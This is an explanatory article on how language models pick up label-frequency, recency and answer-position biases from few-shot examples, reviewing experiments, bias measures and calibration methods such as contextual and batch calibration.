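# How language models pick up label-frequency, recency and answer-position biases from few-shot prompts

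## What can a few examples teach a model besides the intended task?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A user can give the model a task with a few-shot prompt, a text that contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. In-context learning is when the model adapts to a task from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights. It became prominent with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and researchers still rely on it to use and test models.

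Solved examples show a model what kind of answer their author wants. They also show, without the author intending it, which answer occurs most often, which one came last and, in a multiple-choice test, where the correct option appeared in the list. Each of these can shift a model's answers. A shift towards the most frequent answer is called majority-label bias, and a shift towards answers near the end of the prompt is called recency bias. A model may also come to favour one answer position, such as option A.

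### From prompt to answer

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) divides a few-shot prompt into a format, a set of examples and their order. The format is a template with slots, such as "Input: … Sentiment: …". In one of the paper's prompts for GPT-3, the first line labels "Subpar acting." Negative and the second labels "Beautiful film." Positive. The third line gives a new input, "Amazing.", and ends after "Sentiment:".

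The words Negative and Positive are the labels. At the point where the prompt breaks off, the model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, but the experimenter looks only at the two label words. Suppose "Positive" gets 0.30 and "Negative" 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 scattered over other words. Rescaled to add up to one, the two become 0.75 and 0.25, and the experimenter records the answer as Positive. For a set of labels $L$, a new input $x$ and a context $C$ (the format and the examples in their order), the answer is

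$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in L} P(y \mid x, C).$$

This formula includes the context as well as the input. Nothing in the procedure makes the probability depend only on the review's content, so changing the examples, or just their order, can change the answer to the same question.

In multiple-choice tests, the labels are usually letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared the probabilities that 19 open models assigned to each letter. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo did not provide probabilities, so they used the first token it wrote. Both measures may differ from the answer a model would give in a longer response. *Look at the Text* (2024) objects that research on answer preferences had looked only at the first token, and argues that models trained to follow instructions are more robust when researchers read the answer from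 the full text.

Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) use a typical few-shot prompt in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*. It gives three example questions with answers, then asks for the letter of the answer to a "real question". The researchers drew the three examples at random within each subject and used the same three for every question in that subject. Three examples cannot cover four answer letters, so at least one letter never appears as an answer. If the letters are equally common, all three examples share the same letter in one draw out of sixteen.

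### Several rules, one set of examples

Here is a prompt in which that has happened:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
(A) Mercury   (B) Mars
Answer: (A)

Question: Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
(A) Carbon dioxide   (B) Helium
Answer: (A)

Question: Which of these animals is a mammal?
(A) Dolphin   (B) Trout
Answer: (A)

Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
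(A) Iron   (B) Mercury
Answer:
```

The intended rule is to choose the correct option, but unintended rules such as "always answer (A)" fit the three examples just as well. So do "give the most common label so far" and "repeat the last label", though only from the second example on, because the first has no previous label. The examples can't show which rule a model has picked up, and neither can a new question whose correct answer is (A), since all of these rules give that answer. The question about the metal is informative because the intended rule gives (B) and the unintended rules give (A).

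Even so, an answer of (A) would not show which of the unintended rules was at work. For that the experimenter needs a different prompt, say one with four options, examples labelled (B), (B) and (C), and a new question whose correct answer is (D):

| Rule or leaning | Examples A, A, A; correct answer B | Examples B, B, C; correct answer D |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct option | B | D |
| Give the most common label | A | B |
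| Repeat the last label | A | C |
| Always answer (A) | A | A |

In the second prompt, none of the unintended rules fits every example any longer. They can still bias the model by making a label more probable without determining it, and this is how they appear in most experiments.

The metal question has its own flaw. In all three examples the correct option is the longer one, and "Mercury" is longer than "Iron", so choosing "Mercury" could reflect either knowledge of metals or a rule of picking the longer option. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, found that when one class had only short examples and the other only long ones, models learned to use length as a cue to the label, generally from about eight examples on.

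Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, turned the same reasoning into a general method. Take two rules, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to a text. One might go by sentiment and the other by topic. Every example in the prompt satisfies $y = h_1(x) = h_2(x)$: the positive reviews are all about films, the negative ones all about restaurants. Every test item satisfies $h_1(x) \neq h_2(x)$, as a glowing restaurant review does. The score for a rule $h$ is the share of test items on which the model's answer $f(x)$ matches it:

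$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)].$$

With two labels, the scores for the two rules add up to one. A score near one half therefore shows no clear preference, but the model could be either mixing the rules or guessing.

Si and colleagues used prompts of 16 examples, eight per label, and 1,200 test items. They shuffled the examples and corrected for label preferences to keep majority-label and recency bias from affecting the comparison. Two versions of GPT-3 generally classified reviews by sentiment rather than by features such as length. They differed when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The original tended to use surface cues such as shared words, while the version with further training on instructions used meaning. The examples fit both rules equally well, so the difference must come from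 the models themselves.

Prompts can also be ambiguous in this way by accident. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, describe the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", which is meant to elicit a product's maker. North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 and its country, and the model completed the prompt with "America" instead of "Dodge". *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared sets of two, four or eight examples that fit several rules with sets that fit only one. Models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters were more accurate when the examples fit only one rule, and the advantage generally grew with the number of examples.

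Lopsided labels can reduce accuracy more than an ambiguous topic does. Liu (2026) found in *In-Context Fixation* that when all eight examples carried the same label, six small models got at most 12% of the items from the other class right.

### Preferences that need no examples

A model can have a built-in bias, which is a preference for some labels or positions even when the prompt contains no solved examples. Zhao and colleagues found one when GPT-3 sorted DBPedia texts into 14 topics without examples. Each topic was the correct answer equally often in the test set, but GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times more often than "artist".

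Their explanation is common-token bias, a tendency to predict words that were frequent in the model's training text. Across the 14 topics, the frequency of a label's name on the web correlated with how often GPT-3 chose it (r = 0.67). That is a moderate correlation over a small number of labels, so word frequency is probably only part of the explanation. Renaming a category can therefore change how many texts the model assigns to it.

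*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction between contextual bias, which includes majority-label and recency bias, and bias intrinsic to the model. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) add the typical vocabulary of the task as a source of bias that doesn't fit neatly into either category. They gave random words to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and tested whether it labeled them "hate" or "neutral". The model showed no preference for random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 for random words from a collection of tweets for hate-speech detection, even though the words formed no sentence and so expressed no hatred.

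Models also have built-in preferences for particular answer letters, and these are harder to trace to word frequency. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among models of different sizes in the same family, even though those models had learned from the same data. Examples can shift these preferences, but they don't simply replace them. LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, tended to avoid option C without examples and to favour it with five. A few-shot result therefore reflects both the built-in preference and the effect of the examples, and the obvious way to find the built-in part is to remove the examples and measure again.

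### Three ways to measure a preference

**A balanced test set.** The experimenter assembles questions on which every label is correct equally often and counts the model's answers. Zheng and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, with 250 correct answers per letter. LLaMA-30B chose A, B, C and D 34.6%, 27.3%, 22.3% and 15.8% of the time. To put such a skew into one number, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, use the total variation distance between the correct distribution $G$ and the model's distribution $M$:

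$$\mathrm{TVD}(G, M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |G(y) - M(y)|.$$

For LLaMA-30B this comes to 0.119, so about 12% of its answers would have to move to another letter to make the split even.

A count of a model's answers can show a skew but not its cause. Bhatt and Ivanova gave 12 open models prompts with two solved examples and asked them to classify pairs of sentences as 0 (neutral), 1 (the second follows from the first) or 2 (the two contradict each other). Llama 3.1 8B never answered 2. It may have a built-in bias against that digit, or it may be bad at recognising contradictions. The prompt could also be the cause, since two examples can show at most two of the three labels. The count can also hide a bias, because a model that knows every answer will produce an even split even if it strongly favours one label when unsure.

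One way to measure these biases is to keep the examples and replace the new question with a content-free input such as "N/A". Since there is no content to judge, any preference for one label should come from the prompt and the model. In the film-review prompt above, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive, where a neutral prompt would give 50%. This result combines preferences learned from the examples with those built into the model. Repeating the test without the examples gives an estimate of the built-in part.

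The correction's weak point is its assumption that every label fits the dummy input equally well. *LAMPO* (2024) points out that "N/A" is a perfectly good instance of "neutral" or "non-hate", so a high probability for those labels may not be a bias. Fei and colleagues found that correcting GPT-J's answers with "N/A" shifted them towards Positive on sentiment tasks, as would be expected if the model tends to label "N/A" itself Negative. The correction also missed the effect of the tweets' vocabulary, because "N/A" contains none of it. Bhatt and Ivanova found that, on four-option questions, the correction made Llama 3.1 8B's answers more skewed in all four subject groups and lowered accuracy by between 9.5 and 14 points. The letter that model favoured after "N/A" was evidently a poor guide to the letter it favoured after a real question.

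One way to test whether a model prefers some answer options over others is to ask the same questions several times, with the correct option always at A, then always at B, and so on. The questions require the same knowledge each time, so large changes in accuracy point to a preference among the options. With no examples in the prompt, LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% on MMLU in Zheng and colleagues' test when the correct option was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D.

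This evidence cannot separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position, because A is also the first option in the list. Lelièvre and colleagues, who found some models reluctant to choose D, acknowledge that limit. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two preferences by attaching the letters in a random order, and then by removing the letters and having the model give the option itself. They measured how often a model found the correct answer at each of the four letters or positions, and took the standard deviation of those rates. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points in the usual format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that the letters were the main cause, although LLaMA-30B kept a pronounced preference without them. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found the evidence from shuffling inconclusive because the effect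 differed widely between models. It replaced the letters with rare symbols, but the changes were still unpredictable. Both kinds of preference probably exist, in proportions that depend on the model.

Moving the option helps separate learned from built-in bias if one runs the test both with and without examples. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* with eight models, which had to answer MMLU questions without written reasoning. Adding five examples widened the gap between a model's best and worst position from 15.3 to 56.9 points in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and from 1.6 to 10.1 in the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap narrowed in five of the eight models, including GPT-5.2, where it fell from 3.6 to 2.2. So examples can create or weaken a position preference. The comparison does not show which feature of the examples is responsible,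 because adding them introduces their content, labels and order all at once. Isolating the effect of the labels requires prompts that vary them while keeping the rest as constant as possible.

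## How do the number and position of labels change the answers?

In 2021 Zhao and colleagues built prompts that differed mainly in their labels, and they named two effects they observed majority-label bias and recency bias. They tested GPT-3 with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, and its predecessor GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. The tasks were to classify texts from six datasets (including film reviews, news stories and DBPedia topics), complete facts such as "Obama was born in", and extract details such as an airline's name from a sentence. The models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, but later researchers have kept reusing the design.

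### The number of labels

In the most direct test, the researchers gave the smallest GPT-3 four film reviews, each labelled Positive (P) or Negative (N), and varied the mix and order of the labels. The model then judged new reviews, half of them positive. Its answers shifted heavily towards whichever label was more common in the prompt, and accuracy fell. If the labels in the prompt had no influence, the model would have answered Positive about equally often after every prompt, whether it was judging well or guessing.

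A prompt with a single example is as lopsided as a prompt can be. For the smallest GPT-3, one example was often worse than none:

| Task (number of labels) | GPT-3 2.7B, no examples → one | GPT-3 175B, no examples → one |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 57.2% → 67.3% | 71.6% → 93.3% |
| Does one text follow from another? RTE (2) | 44.8% → 49.6% | 57.8% → 62.9% |
| Does one text follow from another? CB (3) | 44.6% → 33.8% | 30.4% → 50.9% |
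| News topics (4) | 44.7% → 33.0% | 43.9% → 62.1% |
| Question types (6) | 31.0% → 24.3% | 47.4% → 57.7% |
| DBPedia topics (14) | 36.0% → 25.9% | 22.0% → 79.3% |

Each one-example figure is an average over five random choices of the example. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy dropped because the model frequently repeated the one label it had seen, which fits the pattern in the table. A model that always repeated the label would be right once in 14 times on the DBPedia topics, but about half the time on a task with two labels. The small model lost no accuracy on the two-label tasks, and the largest model gained on all six tasks. But the only label in a prompt is both the most common and the most recent, so we can't tell from these drops whether the number or position of labels caused them.

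The smallest GPT-3 also repeated answers when it had no fixed list of labels to choose from. In the fact-completion task, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt. One of those four was correct for 24.7% of the questions, so the model repeated them about twice as often as it should have.

*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) tests a smaller intervention on prompts containing two to four examples of each of two labels, the placeholder words "foo" and "bar", in random order. The correct answer to the new question was always "foo". Removing one "foo" example lowered accuracy and removing one "bar" example raised it, except for GPT-J on one dataset. A shift towards the more common label explains both changes. The drop could also mean that the model had less to learn "foo" from, since the word has no relevant meaning outside the prompt, but the rise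 is harder to explain that way because the model did better with less information.

### The position of labels

Balanced prompts are useful for isolating position because neither label has a majority. After PPNN, the smallest GPT-3 strongly favoured Negative. Zhao and colleagues also found a case in which the two biases pulled in opposite directions. After three positive examples and one negative, nearly 90% of the model's answers were Negative. (The paper prints this pattern as "P P N", evidently with a letter missing.)

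A simple model shows what it takes for one example to outweigh three. Suppose that each example pulls the answer towards its own label and that the pulls add up:

$$s = b + w_1y_1 + w_2y_2 + w_3y_3 + w_4y_4.$$

Here $y_i$ is $+1$ if example $i$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative, $w_i$ is the strength of the pull from that position, and $b$ is the built-in bias. The model leans towards Positive when $s$ is above zero. If all four weights are equal, only the count matters, and PPPN leans towards Positive. For PPPN to lean towards Negative, the last weight must be larger than everything on the other side:

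$$w_4 > b + w_1 + w_2 + w_3.$$

With no built-in bias, weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would be just enough for the last label to outweigh the other three, which total 7. On this account, a single tendency to repeat labels, stronger for later ones, could produce both the frequency and recency biases. The two biases favor the same label after NPPP but different labels after PPPN.

Real examples also differ in content, and their effects may not add up so neatly. A built-in preference for Negative would make the result less surprising, because the last example would need less influence to outweigh the others. The mirror-image prompt, NNNP, helps to check for this preference. Without one, NNNP should push the answers about as far towards Positive. None of this explains why the last example would carry so much weight, but one possible explanation is that the network copies recent text.

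Position mattered less in the fact-completion task. The model gave the answers from the first through fourth examples 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points more often than was correct. It repeated the first answer 1.7 times as often as it should have, and the last 2.5 times as often. This is a clear recency bias, but much weaker than in PPPN, where the last label dominated almost completely. Even for this one model, the balance between the two biases depended on the task.

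The fact-completion figures don't fully separate the effects of position and number either. The four raw repetition rates add up to 97%, almost twice the overall rate of 50.2%, probably because some answers appeared in more than one of the four examples and were counted each time.

### Larger and newer models

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that model size helps on some tasks. With four randomly chosen film reviews in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 classified 93.6% of new reviews correctly on average, against 59.1% for the smallest version. A model that accurate can't have favoured either label by much. On news topics, the large model reached only 61.0% with four examples, and 85.9% after the researchers corrected its label probabilities, so it was still strongly biased towards some labels.

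The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of open multilingual models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and includes a close relative of the four-review test. The researchers used every unbalanced mix of four examples and measured how strongly the model's answer depended on the majority label. Their measure was Cramér's V, which for two labels and $n$ answers is

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2/n},$$

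where $\chi^2$ is the usual statistic for testing whether two variables are independent. If the model gives both labels equally often overall, and each label has the majority in half of the prompts, V is simply a difference in percentages. A value of 0.33 then means that the model answers Positive 33 points more often after mostly positive prompts than after mostly negative ones.

V was 0.33 for the model with 2 billion parameters and 0.12 for the one with 7 billion. In the versions with further training on instructions, it fell to 0.04 and 0.01. So on this task the bias shrank with size and almost vanished with instruction training. (The report also has a "recency" test, but that one concerns the order of answer options in prompts without examples, not the last label.)

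Film reviews are an easy task, however, and a low V on an easy task is weak evidence that a model has lost the bias. A model that gets 95% of a balanced test set right after every prompt can't give either label more than 55% of the time, so V stays at or below about 0.1 whichever label the model favours when unsure. Mina et al. (2025), in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, found that some biases had stronger effects on more complex tasks, and warned that majority-label bias is not straightforward to evaluate.

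Larger models still lose accuracy on harder tasks. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning*, drew their examples from a pool of solved cases and varied how lopsided the pool was. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the most common label had 100 times as many cases as the rarest. The test questions stayed balanced. The table gives average results on two topic-classification datasets:

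| Model | Accuracy with a balanced pool | Points lost at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 68.7% | 14.4 |
| OPT-13B | 72.2% | 14.1 |
| OPT-30B | 76.3% | 12.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.9% | 13.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.5% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.9% | 6.9 |

Within each family, the loss shrinks as the models grow, but it never disappears. Factors other than size also matter, since Llama 3 8B lost more than the older and much larger OPT-30B. On news topics, most of the loss came from the rare classes, as majority-label bias would predict.

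Majority-label bias seems to have caused much of the loss, but not all of it. On news topics, correcting the label probabilities for the prompt's bias recovered only about half of the loss. A pool with few cases of a label also has fewer good examples of it to offer. In some prompts, the bias can even help. Most of the selection methods in the study looked for examples that resembled the new question. Similar texts often have the same label, so these prompts tend to contain more examples with the correct label, and a bias towards the majority then favours the right answer. This may be why forcing equal numbers of each label into the prompt reduced OPT-6.7B's average accuracy on four datasets from 45.1% to 42.5%, with the 100-to-1 pool and eight examples.

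The earlier study *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) compared few-shot prompting with supervised learning, in which the examples change the model's weights. Supervised learning lost up to 15% of its performance as the labels became more unbalanced, and in-context learning did better at medium and high imbalance in all three models tested. The researchers concluded that the number of examples per label does not affect in-context learning. The comparison does not establish this, because in-context learning can cope better than supervised learning and still be biased. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the experiments in which researchers changed only the label mix.

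In one such experiment, *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on medical images, with solved examples in the prompt. The models had to say whether a skin lesion was malignant or whether a chest X-ray showed a collapsed lung. When the share of positive examples was raised and the total number kept constant, the models' rate of positive answers rose too, mostly in a nearly straight line. (Claude declined too many of the X-ray questions for its results there to be usable.) All three models clearly had majority-label bias on these tasks, although earlier work had suggested that newer models might be more robust to it.

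In another set of prompts, positive cases were more common among the examples from one group of patients than from another. The models' answers for new patients then differed between the groups, by up to about 30 percentage points between light and dark skin tones but only about 10 between men and women on the X-rays. Xu and colleagues suggest that the difference was larger for skin tone because the models could recognise it in a photograph far more reliably than they could recognise sex in an X-ray. If so, the models gave more weight to the labels of patients who resembled the new one, and a prompt can bias the answers even when it has equal numbers of each label overall.

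*Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) reports an even more lopsided result, though its cause is less clear. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to infer students' learning styles from their conversations with an AI. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o recognised 112 of the 114 "sensing" learners and none of the 39 "intuitive" ones. Answering "sensing" every time would have scored slightly higher. Both models favoured "sensing" more with examples than without.

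The researchers describe this as greater dependence on the majority class. But that class is the majority among the students, and adding examples changes much more than the label counts. On another pair of styles, where the students were split almost evenly, 80 to 73, the examples reversed GPT-4o's preference. The study shows that examples can worsen a skew in models of this generation, but it doesn't show that the number of labels was the reason. Neither this study nor the other experiments here included the strongest models of late 2026.

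### Prompts with hundreds of examples

There is little reason to expect a longer prompt to reduce majority-label bias if the label proportions stay the same. When Gao and colleagues doubled the number of examples for OPT-6.7B from 8 to 16, the model became slightly more accurate overall, but the 100-to-1 pool still lowered its score by 11.5 points, compared with 11.3 with 8 examples.

The position of examples affects the answers less in longer prompts, because each example makes up a smaller part of the prompt. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested prompts with up to a few thousand examples, mostly on open models with about 7 billion parameters. Shuffling the examples changed less than half as many of a model's answers with 1,000 examples as with 10.

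The opposite happened when they grouped the examples by label. They tested a version of Llama 2 on Clinic-150, a dataset of user requests with 151 labels. With few examples, grouping made little difference because most labels appeared at most once. With 1,169 examples, or nearly eight per label, grouping lowered accuracy by 25.7 percentage points.

The two results are compatible. Shuffling a long prompt almost always leaves a variety of labels throughout, including near the end. Random shuffling would practically never produce a sorted prompt, so stability under shuffling isn't evidence about how sorting affects the answers.

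Bertsch and colleagues suggest that sorting examples by label hurts performance because an example is more useful when examples with other labels are nearby. A language model's internal representation of each example depends on the text before it, and in a sorted prompt, most examples are surrounded only by others with the same label. Recency bias could also explain the loss, since a sorted prompt ends with a run of identical labels.

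Either recency bias or poorer representations could explain the drop in accuracy, and telling them apart would require examining the wrong answers. If recency bias is the cause, the wrong answers should cluster on the labels at the end of the prompt, while poorer representations could spread them over many labels. A cleaner test of recency would keep a long prompt well mixed and change only its last few labels.

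Mixing the labels is a sensible precaution under either explanation. Szczęsny et al.'s method for choosing examples balances the classes and alternates between the most and least common ones so that the model recognises more cases of the rare classes.

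## Does the model still know the intended task when its answers are biased?

Given a prompt with three positive film reviews and one negative, the smallest GPT-3 model labelled nearly every new review Negative. It may have missed the task, so that its probabilities were unrelated to whether a review was favourable. Or its probabilities may have differed between good and bad reviews, but a constant bias towards one label made its answers nearly all the same. In the second case, the model "knows" the task in the limited sense that its probabilities still distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

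Accuracy alone can't separate the two. Here are four invented reviews, with the probability of Positive that two imaginary models assign to each:

| Review | Correct label | Task grasped, answers shifted | Task missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm, clever film." | Positive | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| "Great fun throughout." | Positive | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| "Flat and far too long." | Negative | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| "A wasted evening." | Negative | 0.55 | 0.67 |

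Both models answer Positive four times and score 50%. If the cut-off for Positive rises from 0.50 to 0.75, the shifted model gets all four right. No cut-off gets all four right for the other model, because it doesn't give every good review a higher probability of Positive than every bad one.

The difference is easier to see in log-odds, which a simple model splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Positive}\mid x, C)}{P(\text{Negative}\mid x, C)} = t(x) + b(C).$$

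The term $t(x)$ depends on the review, while $b(C)$ is the same for every review that follows a given prompt. We need to estimate $b(C)$ and subtract it to find out whether $t(x)$ still separates good reviews from bad.

### Contextual calibration

The content-free input "N/A" gives an estimate of the shift, and Zhao and colleagues use it to correct the model's answers. They call the procedure contextual calibration:

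1. Put "N/A" in place of the new question and record the probability of each label.
2. For each real question, divide every label's probability by the figure recorded for that label.
3. Answer with the label that has the largest result.

As a formula,

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in L} \frac{P(y\mid x, C)}{P(y\mid \text{N/A}, C)}.$$

Suppose the shifted model in the table has the same bias as GPT-3 had after the two-review prompt, when it rated "N/A" 61.8% Positive and 38.2% Negative. For "Flat and far too long.", dividing each label's probability by its "N/A" probability gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the answer changes to Negative. "A warm, clever film." stays Positive, with 1.46 for Positive and 0.26 for Negative.

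With two labels, the division moves the cut-off for Positive from 0.50 to 0.618 without changing the ranking of the reviews. This makes the correction a useful test, because it can only reveal distinctions the model already makes.

Zhao and colleagues found that, on one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a Positive probability above 0.50. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly, so the model's probabilities still separated good reviews from bad ones almost completely. The researchers chose 0.68 using the correct answers, so the 94% doesn't measure how well "N/A" estimates the shift. Sentiment is an easy task, though, and this was a single prompt.

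Across their tasks, they put the gain from contextual calibration at up to 30 points, and a few of their averages rose by more than that. The smallest GPT-3 with one example in the prompt, which had often done worse than with none, makes a good test case:

| Task (number of labels) | One example, uncorrected | One example, corrected | No examples, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 67.3% | 79.1% | 71.4% |
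| Does one text follow from another? RTE (2) | 49.6% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| Does one text follow from another? CB (3) | 33.8% | 33.0% | 50.0% |
| News topics (4) | 33.0% | 59.6% | 63.2% |
| Question types (6) | 24.3% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| DBPedia topics (14) | 25.9% | 61.6% | 38.7% |

On DBPedia, adding one example seemed to lower the model's accuracy by 10 points without correction, but raised it by 23 points when the results with and without the example were both corrected. So the model had gained something useful from the example, but its tendency to repeat the example's label hid the gain. On RTE, accuracy stays near 50% whatever one does, so the model had probably failed to recognize the task at all.

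A failed correction is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the estimate of the shift may be wrong. The estimate depends heavily on the dummy input. On film reviews with one example, correction raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1% when the dummy input was "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. An experimenter who had tried only "the" would have concluded that the bias lowered accuracy by 3 points rather than 13. Zhao and colleagues average over three dummy inputs to reduce this problem. For the largest GPT-3 on news topics, the result came close to the best that any correction of this kind could achieve. Much of the variation between prompts remained after correction. With four film reviews as examples, the standard deviation of the small model's accuracy across sets of examples fell from 10.2 points to 7.8.

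*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a more basic problem with tasks that use two texts. If the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, the experimenter has to fill both slots with "N/A". The two texts then match, so the model favours the label meaning that one follows from the other. On QNLI, a task of this type, the correction lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a smaller Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%, although the model had obviously recognised the task. The same problem may explain why the correction did not help the small GPT-3 on CB, which also uses pairs of texts.

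### Estimating the shift from real questions

Zhou and colleagues drop the dummy input and use a batch of real questions, without their answers. Their batch calibration averages each label's log-probability over the $M$ questions in the batch and subtracts that average:

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_{y \in L}\Big[\log P(y\mid x_i, C) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P(y\mid x_j, C)\Big].$$

In the invented example, this moves the shifted model's cut-off to about 0.74, and all four of its answers are right. For the model that missed the task, the cut-off moves to 0.68, and it now answers Positive twice and Negative twice but still gets only two reviews right. Subtracting the average tends to balance the answers whether or not the model can do the task, so only a rise in accuracy is evidence of an ability that the bias had hidden.

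The method also assumes that the batch contains each label about equally often. If nine in ten reviews in a batch are positive, a high average for Positive is mostly correct, and subtracting it would turn right answers into wrong ones.

On 13 tasks with one example per label, average accuracy came out as follows:

| Model | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
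| PaLM 2-S | 66.2% | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2% | 77.8% | 81.1% |

On QNLI, batch calibration raised the larger model's accuracy from 64.7% to 87.9%, so the uncorrected score was far below what the model could do. About ten unlabelled questions were enough to estimate the correction well. Bhatt and Ivanova compared three corrections on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and also found that batch calibration generally improved accuracy more than contextual calibration. On four-option questions, it gave the largest gains of the three.

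Neither method can help a model that has the labels reversed. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) makes this point about all such corrections, which can shift the boundary between labels but can't change its orientation. If a model consistently gives bad reviews a higher Positive probability than good ones, its accuracy is poor at every cut-off, even though its probabilities contain all the information needed to sort the reviews. The problem is worse with many labels, where a model can mix up some of them and not others. Detecting these reversals and mix-ups requires examples with known answers.

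### Measuring bias apart from accuracy

Most of this work infers the bias from the accuracy that a correction recovers. Reif and Schwartz (2024) argue in *Beyond Performance* that this can mislead, since a correction may improve accuracy and still leave a strong preference for one label. They measure the preference directly, in two ways. The first is the relative standard deviation (RSD) of the accuracy on each label:

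$$\mathrm{RSD} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{acc}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{y\in L}(\mathrm{acc}_y - \mathrm{acc})^2}.$$

A model that gets 98% of the "yes" questions right and 42% of the "no" questions has an average accuracy of 70% and an RSD of 0.4. The second measure, BiasScore, is the total variation distance between the model's average label probabilities and an even split. It first averages the probabilities over questions with the same correct label, so that an uneven test set doesn't distort the result.

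BiasScore and RSD can differ sharply. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every question has a BiasScore of only 0.05, but its RSD is 1 because it always answers "yes".

Reif and Schwartz tested ten open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks. With eight examples in the prompt, RSD was still around 0.4, and further examples hardly lowered it. Instruction tuning made the models' results more even across labels (lower RSD) but often moved their average probabilities further from an even split (higher BiasScore). In the two-label tasks, an uneven mix of labels among the eight examples had little effect on either measure unless one label had at most one example.

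Contextual calibration improved these models' accuracy little or not at all, and it made the instruction-trained ones more biased on both measures. The researchers suggest this may be because inputs like "N/A" were rare in that training. Their own correction uses the examples already in the prompt. It removes one example, has the model label it using the others, and repeats this for each example. The average of the resulting probabilities, with each label weighted equally, replaces the estimate from "N/A". With 8 or 16 examples, this correction beat the two based on artificial inputs by a wide margin, but considerable differences between labels remained.

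The remaining RSD is not necessarily caused by a shift, since RSD also rises when a model finds "no" questions harder. The prompts with the worst results also tended to have the highest RSD (r = −0.74 for Llama 2 7B). This is consistent with bias causing many of the poor results, but part of the correlation arises because the RSD formula divides by accuracy.

### When a model gives everything the same label

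The test is clearest when a model gives one answer to almost every question. Guo and Yuan (2026) studied such cases in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, using five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Two were ordinary language models, and three were diffusion models, which start from blanks and fill them in over several steps. The examples in the prompt were balanced or nearly balanced, so majority-label bias can't explain the results. The researchers also varied the words used as labels.

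The choice of label words made a large difference. With "circle" and "square" as labels, the models heavily favoured "circle" in 170 of 172 settings with four or more examples. With "strong" and "weak", all five models performed well. For ten pairs of opposites, the researchers used the same film reviews and changed only the label words, so the content of the reviews can't explain differences among those pairs.

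Guo and Yuan then applied the corrections to 45 settings, each with eight examples, in which a model had collapsed onto one label. Batch calibration restored balance in all 45 and accuracy in 36, while contextual calibration repaired only 16. The subtraction produces balance almost by design, so the 36 is the figure that matters, although Guo and Yuan treat the balance in all 45 as proof of a constant shift. The model still had usable information about the right answer in those 36 settings, but had none left in the other nine once the shift was removed.

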